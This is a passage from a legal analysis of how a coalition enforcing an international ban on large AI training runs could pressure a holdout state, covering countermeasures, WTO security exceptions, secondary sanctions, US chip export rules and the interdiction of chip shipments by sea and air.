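Besides being proportionate, countermeasures must meet other conditions. As Franchini explains, a state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, and its measures must be temporary, reversible where possible and consistent with fundamental human rights. In 2001 the International Law Commission deliberately left open whether a state that has not itself been injured may take countermeasures on behalf of others. The question is still disputed, though Franchini finds that scholars have increasingly accepted such measures.

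The coalition can take countermeasures only in response to a breach, and a careful holdout may never commit one. It has signed nothing, and no customary rule forbids its training run. If it has assessed the risks, consulted other states and regulated the project properly, it has probably met its duty to prevent harm as well. If a coalition member took countermeasures and a tribunal later found no prior breach, that member would itself have broken the law, and the holdout could take countermeasures against it.

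### Treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

Several successful treaties require their parties to limit trade with states that have not joined. The best known is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties banned imports of the main controlled substances from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. These rules discouraged manufacturers from moving to countries outside the protocol and gave governments a commercial reason to join. Every UN member has since joined, although this was also due in large part to a fund that helped developing countries pay for substitutes.

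The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three groups by danger. Parties may not send the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, to any non-party. They stopped trading the second group with non-parties in 2000. They may export the third group, which has large industrial uses, to a non-party only with a certificate stating who will use the chemicals and for what. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste bans trade with non-parties but lets a party make a separate agreement with one if the waste will be handled just as safely. The United States has never joined the Basel Convention and trades waste under such agreements.

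The draft agreement's presumption against chip sales to non-parties follows the same model, but it lacks the Montreal Protocol's useful exemption for non-parties that comply. Under Article 4(8) of the protocol, a non-party is exempt from the trade restrictions if the parties find that it fully complies with the control measures and it has submitted data to show this. A comparable clause would let a state buy AI chips if it kept its training runs below 10^24 FLOP and allowed others to check, even if it rejected the Executive Council's authority. The coalition would then base its trade restrictions on a state's conduct, whether or not the state had signed.

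In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body faulted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States required other governments to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed other countries to use comparable programmes.

The WTO has never ruled on whether a treaty's parties can lawfully apply trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol to a WTO member that has not joined the treaty. When governments agreed in 2001 to negotiate on how environmental treaties fit with WTO rules, they limited the talks to trade among each treaty's parties and expressly protected the WTO rights of members outside it. A member that stays out of a treaty can therefore insist on its ordinary trading rights.

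### The WTO security exception

Those rights include access to exports. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids most bans on imports from and exports to other members. If the holdout belongs to the WTO, as most states do, a coalition member that bars its companies from selling it chips needs an exception. Remote computing falls under a separate agreement on services, under which a member's obligations depend largely on what it has promised for that sector.

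The obvious exception is Article XXI(b), which lets a member take certain actions that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". These include actions relating to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, and actions "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether a WTO panel could review a member's use of this exception.

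In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel ruled on whether a state can decide for itself that the security exception covers its trade restrictions. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia and the United States both argued that the decision belonged entirely to the state invoking the exception. *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) describes the panel's approach. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and said that political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to defence, military or public-order interests. It left the state to define its own essential security interests in good faith. It then asked whether the measures were a plausible way to protect those interests, which is a low bar. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

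Later panels have used the same method with different results. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. It allowed measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but found no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 panels rejected American security claims over tariffs on steel and aluminium, and over a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese, finding in each case that the situation was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

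The chip embargo would easily pass the plausibility test, since withholding chips is an obvious way to prevent a large training run. Proving an emergency would be harder. The coalition would argue that a project that could cause human extinction is a graver threat than a border conflict. The holdout would reply that it has threatened nobody, that experts disagree about the danger, and that a dispute over who may build AI is a political difference of the kind the 2019 panel excluded. Tension between the two sides might strengthen the coalition's case, but a panel could be suspicious if that tension came mainly from the coalition's own threats to bomb the data centre.

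Vidigal and Challet (2025) conclude in *Secondary Sanctions under General and Security Exceptions* that where judges can review a security claim, the outcome depends on how a state has designed its sanctions, whether they target military products or services, and whether the state can show an essential security risk. AI chips are a difficult case because a weapons laboratory or a hospital can use the same chip. The coalition's claim would be stronger if the holdout's armed forces were going to use the cluster.

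Vidigal and Challet also consider the GATT's general exceptions, which have more detailed criteria. The United States used the exception for protecting public morals to defend tariffs on Chinese goods, but lost in 2020 because it had not shown how the tariffs served that aim. The exception for measures necessary to protect human life would suit an AI embargo better, but the coalition would have to prove the embargo was necessary, and a panel could ask whether inspections would be enough.

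Coalition members that lost a WTO case over an embargo would face limited consequences. A panel usually takes well over a year, and the losing member normally has to withdraw the measure but not pay for past losses. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a member that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did with the steel and Hong Kong rulings. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on them. A coalition could therefore keep an unlawful embargo in force for years, though its members would find it harder to hold others to WTO rules afterwards.

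Outside the WTO, whether a state can defend such measures on security grounds depends largely on the treaty's wording. Ruys and Ryngaert point out that some treaties protect measures a state "considers" necessary, which leaves the state considerable discretion, while others protect only measures that are necessary, which a court can decide. In 2023 the International Court of Justice applied a treaty of the second kind and rejected the United States' security defence of its measures against Iranian companies' assets.

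### Secondary sanctions

If a coalition embargo stops American and Dutch companies from selling to the holdout, a company in a country outside the coalition can take over the business, which trade lawyers call backfilling. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by penalising foreigners in third countries for dealing with the target. Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre (2025) write in *The Cambridge Handbook of Secondary Sanctions and International Law* that only the United States has clearly adopted and effectively enforced such sanctions, for example over Iran and Cuba.

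Lawyers disagree about what counts as a secondary sanction. The handbook chapter *'Secondary Sanctions'* (2024) limits the term to measures against foreigners whose only link to the sanctioning state is that they deal with its target. Ruys and Ryngaert also include fines that the United States imposes because a foreign deal involved dollars or American technology, though American lawyers often regard these fines as primary sanctions. The broader definition is more useful here because both kinds of measure raise the same legal difficulty.

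Ruys and Ryngaert distinguish measures that deny foreigners access to a country's own market from those that punish them for what they did elsewhere. The Iran Sanctions Act mostly works by denying access. It requires the US government to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on an offending foreign company, such as refusing it export licences, excluding it from government contracts, or barring its executives from the country.

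Under customary law, a government may arguably impose secondary sanctions that deny access to its territory or market, because foreigners normally have no general right to enter or do business there. States already close their ports to ships because of what those ships did on the high seas. In 2017 several Gulf states closed their ports to all vessels coming from or going to Qatar. Members of the Arab League have long blacklisted foreign companies that do business with Israel. The United States passed laws to counteract that boycott but has not called it a violation of international law.

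Critics object that this lets a government do indirectly what it may not do directly. They argue that the United States has no authority to forbid a Turkish bank from dealing with Iran, and that it uses the threat of exclusion to enforce that prohibition. They add that other governments have repeatedly protested the American programmes as a whole. The threat can also be overwhelming. *‘Secondary Sanctions’* calls the loss of an American correspondent account, which foreign banks need for dollar payments, "a commercial death sentence for most businesses".

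A severe effect does not by itself make the measure unlawful, however, and governments on both sides of this dispute use market access to influence conduct abroad. The European Union does so with its rules on timber and aviation emissions. Under customary international law, the argument for allowing states to deny access is therefore stronger than the argument against it, at least where no treaty has promised access.

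Many states have made trade commitments that secondary sanctions could breach. In 1996 Massachusetts began adding 10 per cent to the price of bids for state contracts from companies that did business with Myanmar. The European Community and Japan complained to the WTO that this broke an agreement on government procurement. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 2000 on domestic grounds, so the WTO never ruled. Ruys and Ryngaert think that barring a third-country firm's goods could also break Article XI of the GATT. They think the security exception is a weaker defence here than for sanctions on the target itself, because a company that trades with the target is much further removed from the threat.

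Countermeasures are also little help, since a state may direct them only at the wrongdoer. Even if the holdout had broken international law, the reseller's government would not have broken it by allowing the sale. Franchini makes an exception for embargoes ordered by the Security Council, because a government that lets its companies ignore one is itself in breach. In 1996 the United States threatened foreign companies that supplied military or aviation equipment to Libya, which was under UN sanctions, or invested in oil and gas in Libya or Iran. Franchini argues that this exception could justify the measures that matched the UN sanctions on Libya. It could not justify the measures against Iran, because Iran was not under UN sanctions at the time.

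### Penalties and the need for a connection

A state needs more justification to fine or imprison people than to close its market to them. To punish people for conduct abroad, it needs jurisdiction, which in practice means a substantial connection to the conduct. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid American authorities $8.9 billion over payments that involved Sudan, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. The United States and its defenders have relied on several connections to justify such penalties.

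Banks outside the United States usually clear dollar payments through banks inside it. American officials treat this as exporting a financial service from the United States. Reza Zarrab, a gold trader accused of helping Iran evade sanctions, challenged that theory after his arrest in Florida in 2016. He argued that he had arranged payments between foreigners through foreign banks, and that an American bank had merely handled the money on the way. A New York judge rejected the argument.

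Ruys and Ryngaert consider the connection too weak, since the real transaction is between foreigners and many commodity contracts are priced in dollars by convention. But they acknowledge that foreign governments have protested surprisingly little, and more often about the size of the fines than about jurisdiction. If that continues, the American claim may become easier to defend.

**Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States extends this power to foreign companies that Americans own or control, but under international law a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. In 1965 the US government ordered the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying vehicles for China. A French court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and complete the sale.

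**Goods and technology.** In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment containing American parts or technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods have no nationality and that American law does not continue to apply to them abroad. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its goods despite the ban, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. Ruys and Ryngaert largely accept the European argument, but they would allow restrictions on goods that merely pass through another country on the way to the target, and on buyers that promised not to resell as a condition of the export licence.

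A state may punish some acts by foreigners abroad that threaten its security or other vital interests, such as counterfeiting its currency. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that this can justify sanctions over Iran or Cuba, because they are not convinced that either country poses the kind of threat the United States describes.

Advocates of an AI ban have a better case for using this principle, since they believe that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If a government could prove that a particular shipment was for a superintelligence project, punishing the seller would be easier to defend than punishing a hotel chain for investing in Cuba. But the government would need evidence about that specific project, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP would probably not produce a superintelligence. Any state can also invoke the principle, so a government that thought its survival depended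 on having its own AI could use it to punish foreign companies for joining the embargo.

Governments have a stronger claim to regulate schemes set up solely to evade their rules than sales by independent traders with ordinary commercial reasons for selling. A Dutch chip company, for example, could not avoid Dutch law by creating a foreign subsidiary with no other business and instructing it to sell to the holdout state.

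A treaty can strengthen a state's claim to jurisdiction over conduct only weakly connected to it. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials requires its parties to assert jurisdiction over bribery committed wholly or partly on their territory. The draft agreement could similarly require parties to prosecute illegal chip sales that had any link to their territory. This would settle the question of jurisdiction among the parties, but a seller from a non-party state could still object. Ruys and Ryngaert suggest that a convention with wide membership can make such claims look like the defence of a shared value instead of one state's foreign policy.

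### Resistance

The European Union's main defence is its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions and lets them sue to recover losses those sanctions cause. The EU extended it in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. European companies left Iran anyway, because most valued the American market more. Ruys and Ryngaert conclude that the statute has become "mostly a paper tiger". A European payment channel for trade with Iran completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

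The statute can still matter in court. In 2018 a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under American sanctions. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Bank Melli Iran* that the statute applies even if no American authority has ordered a company to comply with the sanctions. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests it did so because of the sanctions, the company must prove otherwise. The German court could annul the termination, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. The court should also consider whether the company had asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

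The statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, so a European distributor that stopped supplying the holdout under American pressure would not automatically face the same problem. The EU would first have to add the AI sanctions to the annex, which it would be unlikely to do if it supported the ban.

China has broader tools. Rules issued in January 2021 let its commerce ministry forbid companies in China to obey foreign laws that improperly restrict their trade with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 bars anyone from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets victims sue. If China helped lead the coalition, it could decline to use these laws against the ban. If it stayed out, a chip distributor with offices in Shanghai and California might be unable to obey both governments.

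Most governments condemn unilateral sanctions in principle. Almost every year since 1992, the UN General Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024 and 165 to 7 in 2025. In June 2025 the Assembly also declared 4 December an annual day against unilateral coercive measures, by 116 votes to 51. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization objects that sanctions imposed through one country's legislation lack the consent on which international law is based.

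These votes do not amount to a customary ban on sanctions. Ruys and Ryngaert cite the legal scholar Alexandra Hofer, who finds a clear divide between developed and developing countries on the issue and concludes that the resolutions do not meet the requirements for a new customary rule. Some critics of secondary sanctions have begun to use similar methods. Ruys and colleagues note that the EU and China have considered secondary sanctions, mainly to stop evasion of their own measures. In October 2025 China announced controls on some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

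### A reseller and the American chip rule

Suppose the holdout gets 5,000 of its 20,000 chips from a distributor in a third country that has not joined the ban. Nvidia designed the chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The distributor bought them lawfully for about $155 million, and its country has no law against reselling them.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls certain items made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory that relies on equipment made with it. The rule generally covers advanced chips, because chip designers and factories depend on American software and machines. In October 2023 the government used the rule against two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Foundries anywhere then needed an American licence to send chips to these companies, according to Sandler, Travis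 & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The United States has repeatedly changed which destinations its export rules cover. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule would also have controlled the export of some models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The holdout's planned run is a tenth of that size. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it was rescinding the rule.

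On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company operates elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023 and describes it as still fully in force.

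In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relaxed part of its policy and began reviewing exports of some commercially available AI chips to China and Macau case by case (BIS, 2026). Requests to send the same chips there from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A holdout might ask why the United States calls the holdout's chip purchases an emergency when it would sell AI chips to China, its main rival.

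The rules were written with American policy towards China in mind, and they do not enforce a ban on superintelligence. If the holdout and its distributor had no connection to a country on the American lists, the resale might need no licence until the US government changed its regulations. It could do that quickly, but the new rule would not normally apply to a sale that was already complete.

Even then, the legal basis for fining the distributor would be weak. On Ruys and Ryngaert's reasoning, an American-made chip loses its connection to the United States once it is exported, and a chip made in Taiwan with American software has an even weaker connection. Defenders of the rule can answer that manufacturers accept American conditions when they buy the software and machines, and that most of the industry complies. But companies may comply because they need American suppliers, so their compliance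 does not show that their governments accept the rule as law.

The United States has a stronger legal case if it cuts off supplies to the distributor, or to anyone who supplies it, because it is controlling access to its own technology. It could also require Nvidia to sell only to buyers that promise in writing not to resell to the non-member state. Enforcing that promise would not depend on a general claim to regulate foreign trade. A seller could track who had signed it and refuse future orders from anyone who broke it.

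The holdout could turn to Chinese chips instead. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS has warned that even using certain Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, risks violating American export controls. China is unlikely to accept that claim, so the coalition would need China to impose its own export controls to cut off this supply.

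All of these measures work best before delivery. If the threat of sanctions scared off the distributor, the holdout would have 15,000 chips instead of 20,000, and its run would take about 19 days instead of 14.5. The distributor's 5,000 chips alone could pass the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days. Fining the distributor after delivery would not recover the chips, though it might deter the next distributor.

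### From safest to most contested

The coalition's safest way to reach the distributor is through the distributor's own government, which has undisputed authority over it. *‘Secondary Sanctions’* describes how the EU widens its sanctions by inviting other countries to adopt matching ones. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American lobbying, so exporters there must follow their own governments' laws. Persuading a government may take months and require concessions, such as a guaranteed supply of chips for ordinary uses.

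The ranking below assumes that the Security Council has ordered nothing and that the holdout belongs to the WTO.

| Measure, safest first | Why it ranks there |
|---|---|
| Ending aid, research exchanges and other favours | Retorsion, unless a treaty promises them |
| Persuading the reseller's government to ban the sale | That government has clear authority over the reseller, though it may need a trade exception of its own |
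| Making buyers promise not to resell chips | Rests on the buyer's consent, though a rule that singles out the holdout may still need a trade exception |
| Refusing to sell AI chips to the holdout | Lawful under custom, but WTO members need the security exception and must prove an emergency |
| Denying a reseller access to coalition markets | Probably lawful under custom, but may break trade treaties with the reseller's country |
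| Banning the holdout's unrelated exports, such as clothing or coffee | Hard to connect to the danger from AI |
| Suspending treaty duties as a countermeasure | Unlawful if the holdout has committed no prior breach |
| Fining a foreign reseller because the chips contain or depend on American technology | A weak connection that other governments have disputed since 1982 |
| Fining a foreign reseller only because it was paid in dollars | Most scholars who have studied the question reject this basis, though few governments have formally protested |
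| Punishing a foreign reseller with no link except the alleged danger | Depends entirely on proving the threat, and invites other states to claim the same power |

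## Stopping shipments of chips at sea, in port and in the air

On 9 December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles and 23 containers of nitric acid, an ingredient of rocket fuel, under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had ordered the missiles, and two days later the United States let the ship deliver them. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström, 2005) quotes the White House explanation that navies could stop and search the ship but had "no clear authority to seize the shipment of Scud missiles".

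A coalition that found AI chips on their way to the holdout could face the same problem, because no general rule forbids the holdout from buying them. Suppose the distributor ignores the threat of sanctions and ships its 5,000 chips. Whether the coalition may interdict the cargo (stop, search or seize it in transit) depends on where the chips are and who is carrying them.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

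After the *So San* incident embarrassed the United States, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Its members cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. Eleven countries founded it, and more than 100 have since endorsed it. Under its Statement of Interdiction Principles, they pledge to search suspect ships that fly their own flags and to "seriously consider" letting other members search them. They also pledge to stop suspect ships in their ports and waters, and to make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection.

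None of this gives a navy any power it lacked in 2002. Members promise to act only as far as national and international law already allow, and Ahlström concludes that they did not intend even these promises to be legally binding. The principles do not mention boarding another country's ship on the high seas without that country's consent. The United States tried to include a power to stop suspect ships in Security Council Resolution 1540, but dropped the idea after China and others resisted.

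The initiative mainly helps governments share intelligence and use the powers they already have. In October 2003, the United States and Britain suspected that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. At their request, Germany asked the owner to divert the ship to an Italian port, where the authorities found and confiscated undeclared centrifuge parts. No one had to board the ship by force at sea. A coalition could make the same request of a shipping line carrying chips, and a line that valued its business with coalition members would probably agree.

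### In port

A merchant ship that enters a foreign port comes under that country's law. Customs officers can open its containers and seize goods that the country forbids people to import, export or carry through. If the ship carrying the distributor's chips calls at a coalition port on the way, the government there can stop the shipment.

A state needs a national law that covers the cargo before it can seize a shipment. In 1999 Indian officials searched a North Korean freighter, the *Ku Wol San*, found missile parts apparently bound for Pakistan, and confiscated them because the ship had not declared them. According to Ahlström, India later said it would have let a properly declared cargo continue, since carrying war material to another country was not enough to justify a seizure. Coalition members should therefore extend their chip controls to goods in transit before the first shipment arrives.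 Members of the World Trade Organization also owe one another freedom of transit, so they would need to rely on the security exception that Russia used against Ukraine.

The distributor could use a ship that avoids coalition ports, but the coalition could then close its ports to any shipping line that carries AI chips to the holdout. Customary law probably allows this, as it does other denials of access. A shipping line would then have to choose between carrying one customer's cargo and keeping its access to American and Chinese ports.

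### Through territorial waters

A ship that sails past a country without calling there is much harder to stop. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts most of its rules, including those on navigation, as customary law.

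The convention gives a coalition member little support for arguing that passage is not innocent because the cargo could help build a dangerous AI system. Article 19 says that passage must not prejudice the coastal state's peace, good order or security, but the activities it lists are things a ship does during its passage, such as spying or launching aircraft. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared that this list was exhaustive and that ships have the right of innocent passage whatever their cargo. Under Article 23, even ships carrying nuclear substances can exercise this right. Article 24 forbids discrimination against ships carrying cargo to a particular state, and an embargo on the holdout would require such discrimination.

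The coastal state has more power over a ship that has just left one of its ports, because Article 27 lets it board the ship in the territorial sea to investigate a crime. It may also declare a contiguous zone up to 24 miles from the coast and enforce its customs law there, but only to prevent or punish breaches within its territory or territorial sea. In international straits such as the Strait of Malacca, coastal states may not hamper passage.

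Customs powers do not extend further out. In 1997 Guinea arrested the tanker *Saiga*, which had been selling fuel to fishing boats off Guinea's coast. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that Guinea could not apply its customs law in its exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 miles from the coast where a state controls natural resources. The tribunal ordered Guinea to pay about $2.1 million to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where the ship was registered.

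### On the high seas

Beyond territorial waters, Article 92 gives authority over a ship to its flag state, the country where it is registered. Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent on reasonable suspicion that it is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or really has the warship's nationality. A treaty can add other grounds. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation.

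Carrying AI chips is not on the list, and neither is carrying nuclear weapons. The coalition's options therefore depend on where the ship is registered. A coalition member can search ships on its own register or let another navy do so. For a ship registered in a third country, the coalition has to ask that country for permission. The holdout would refuse permission for ships on its own register.

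The holdout could also send its navy to collect the chips. They would easily fit on a warship, because 5,000 chips in standard eight-chip servers weigh about 80 tonnes. On the high seas, warships and government ships on non-commercial service are immune from every other state's jurisdiction. Warships are also immune in foreign ports. Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship in 2012 after a creditor sued Argentina over unpaid debts, and the Tribunal ordered its release.

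Searching a merchant ship at sea is also difficult in practice. The largest container ships carry more than 20,000 standard containers in tight stacks, so a boarding team would need to know which one to open and might have to take the ship into port to reach it. But a voyage of several weeks gives the coalition time to identify the right container and to ask the flag state for help.

### In the air

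The distributor would more likely send the chips by air, since one large cargo plane could carry all 5,000 and arrive within a day. Under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), each state has exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea, and aircraft have no right of innocent passage there.

Unscheduled civil flights may generally cross another country without permission, but they must land if told to. Scheduled flights need permission, although many countries have given one another's airlines a general right to fly over their territory. Military and other state aircraft always need permission, so coalition members could stop the holdout's air force from carrying chips over their territory.

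In October 2012 Turkish fighter jets forced a Syrian airliner flying from Moscow to Damascus to land in Ankara, where officials confiscated part of its cargo. Turkey said the cargo was military equipment, while Russia said it was radar parts that it could legally export. A coalition member that forced down a plane carrying AI chips could expect a similar dispute over what the chips were for.

If the pilot ignored an order to land, the coalition could not legally shoot the plane down. After a Soviet fighter destroyed a South Korean airliner in 1983, governments amended the Chicago Convention to require states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. There is also no equivalent, for aircraft over the high seas, of the right to board a ship. Ahlström notes that most seizures of air cargo happen at customs before the plane leaves. To stop chips flown directly from the distributor's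 country to the holdout, the coalition would again need the help of the distributor's government.

### Ways to obtain consent

The United States has tried to arrange consent before it needs to board a ship. In 2004 it signed agreements with Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, which together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, and eight other flag states later made similar ones. When an American vessel meets a suspect ship, the United States asks the flag state to confirm the ship's registration and permit a search. The flag state can agree, refuse, or send its own officers. If Liberia or Panama acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the United States may presume that it agrees. The Marshall Islands has four hours. The flag state keeps the primary right to seize the cargo and prosecute the crew, but can waive it.

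Governments disagree about whose consent is enough. Chatham House's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005), a summary of a discussion among lawyers and officials, records that the United States would act on the permission of the ship's master, while Britain thought it needed the flag state's. Several speakers said they knew of no PSI interdiction on the high seas made without consent.

A 2005 protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation uses a similar procedure. It requires parties to criminalize knowingly transporting biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by sea, along with certain materials, equipment and software meant for making them. A party that suspects a ship of this may ask the flag state for permission to board. A flag state may choose to declare in advance that others can board if it hasn't replied within four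 hours.

The Security Council went further with North Korea. In 2016 it required every state to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea through its territory. In 2017 the United States proposed letting navies use force to inspect listed ships on the high seas, but dropped the proposal during negotiations. The Council instead called on states to inspect suspect ships with the flag state's consent. If the flag state refused, it had to send the ship to a port for inspection. Later that year the Council required states to seize ships in their ports if they had reasonable grounds to believe the ships had been involved in banned trade.

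All of these arrangements would need changes before they covered a commercial shipment of chips to the holdout.

| Arrangement | What it covers now | What the coalition would need |
|---|---|---|
| PSI principles | Weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems and related materials | A new political statement on AI chips, which would create no legal power |
| American boarding agreements | The same kinds of cargo | An amendment or new agreement with each flag state |
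| 2005 protocol | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and items meant for making them | An amendment, which would bind only states that accepted it |
| North Korea resolutions | Cargo and ships connected with North Korea | A new resolution on the holdout, which a permanent member could veto |

The chips might already qualify if the coalition had evidence that the holdout would use them to design nuclear weapons. Evidence that the holdout planned to train a large general-purpose model would not be enough.

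A treaty banning AI could include a boarding clause. Each party would agree in advance to let other parties search ships on its register for AI chips bound for a non-party, and failure to answer a request within two hours would count as permission. Article 110 allows boarding under powers granted by treaty, so these searches would be lawful among the parties. Flag states outside the ban could accept the clause in a separate agreement, but they might hesitate because they compete for shipowners' business, and owners who disliked the searches could register elsewhere.

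The Security Council could remove the need for the flag state's consent, as it has for shipments of oil and arms. In 1966 it authorised Britain to stop tankers, by force if necessary, from bringing oil to Mozambique for the breakaway government in Rhodesia. In 2016 it let states inspect ships off Libya that they suspected of breaking the arms embargo, provided they first made good-faith efforts to get consent.

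Even then, navies may hesitate. In November 2020 a German team on an EU mission boarded a Turkish-registered ship off Libya after Turkey did not answer a request for consent to board. The team broke off the search when Turkey objected.

### Arguments for boarding without consent

Some governments have cited self-defence to justify boarding foreign ships without permission. During the Algerian war, France searched ships suspected of carrying arms to the rebels, but the flag states strongly criticised the searches. In January 2002 Israel seized the *Karine A* in the Red Sea with a large cargo of weapons that it said were for the Palestinian Authority. It described the operation as self-defence against an imminent threat.

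One lawyer at Chatham House thought that self-defence could justify stopping a ship, but only if the danger was overwhelming and left no other choice. Another replied that Article 110 is a special rule for boarding ships, which a general right of self-defence cannot override. Even on the first view, the coalition would have a weak case, because chips in a container are further from harming anyone than the weapons on the *Karine A* were, and the coalition would still have time to act after the chips arrived.

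A government might instead call the boarding a countermeasure to the holdout's failure to assess or regulate its project. But boarding a ship infringes the flag state's rights, and if the flag state is a third country, the holdout's breach does not entitle the coalition to infringe them. The argument is stronger for a merchant ship registered in the holdout state, but countermeasures may not involve force, and boarding parties are usually armed.

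Courts have sometimes treated limited force at sea as policing rather than as force that the UN Charter forbids. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas to protect fish stocks. Spain complained to the International Court of Justice that this was an unlawful use of force. The Court found that boarding, arrest and minimum force were a normal part of enforcing fishing rules. But it made this finding only to decide whether it had jurisdiction. It concluded that Canada had excluded such disputes, so it never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful. In 2007, however, an arbitration tribunal held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force when its navy ordered an oil rig out of disputed waters, and rejected Suriname's defence that the order was a countermeasure.

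The holdout would probably accuse the coalition of piracy, as North Korea did over the *So San* and Russia has done over recent tanker seizures. The accusation is legally wrong, because piracy means acts by a private ship for private ends. Völkerrechtsblog's *Adding Fuel to the Fire?* (2026) cites Douglas Guilfoyle, a scholar of the law of the sea, who argues that acts are private if no state has sanctioned them. A navy acting on orders is therefore not committing piracy, although it may still be breaking the law of the sea.

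### Boarding ships without a nationality

Governments have most often justified recent boardings on the ground that the ship was stateless. Russia, Iran and Venezuela have exported oil in a "shadow fleet" of tankers with obscure owners, and many of these ships fly the flags of countries that have not registered them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has identified 587 ships with false flags.

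On 10 December 2025 American forces boarded the *Skipper* in the Caribbean and seized the ship and its cargo of about 1.6 million barrels of Venezuelan crude oil. The ship was flying Guyana's flag, but Guyana said the ship was not on its register. American officials publicly justified the seizure with a US court warrant based on sanctions. But as EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* explains, one country's sanctions do not give it a general right to board foreign ships. Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper* concludes that the boarding was lawful because the ship was stateless, but that the right to keep the ship and its oil is unsettled. The Law of the Sea Convention sets out what a navy may do after finding pirates, but not what it may do after finding that a ship is stateless.

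The United States has long held that any country may apply its own law to a stateless ship. Other governments think that a state also needs some connection to the ship, such as the nationality of its owner or crew. State practice is divided, and Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* considers both positions legally defensible. On the American view, a coalition member could use its own export laws to seize chips from a stateless ship. On the other view, a member without such a connection could check the ship's papers but might have to let the chips go.

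A state can try to protect such a ship, as Russia did before a second American seizure. The Coast Guard first tried to board the *Bella 1* in December 2025, when the ship had a false Guyanese flag. During a pursuit of more than two weeks, the ship changed its name to *Marinera* and received a temporary Russian registration, and Russia asked the United States to stop the pursuit. American forces seized the ship south of Iceland on 7 January 2026 with British help, and the American and British governments both said it was stateless.

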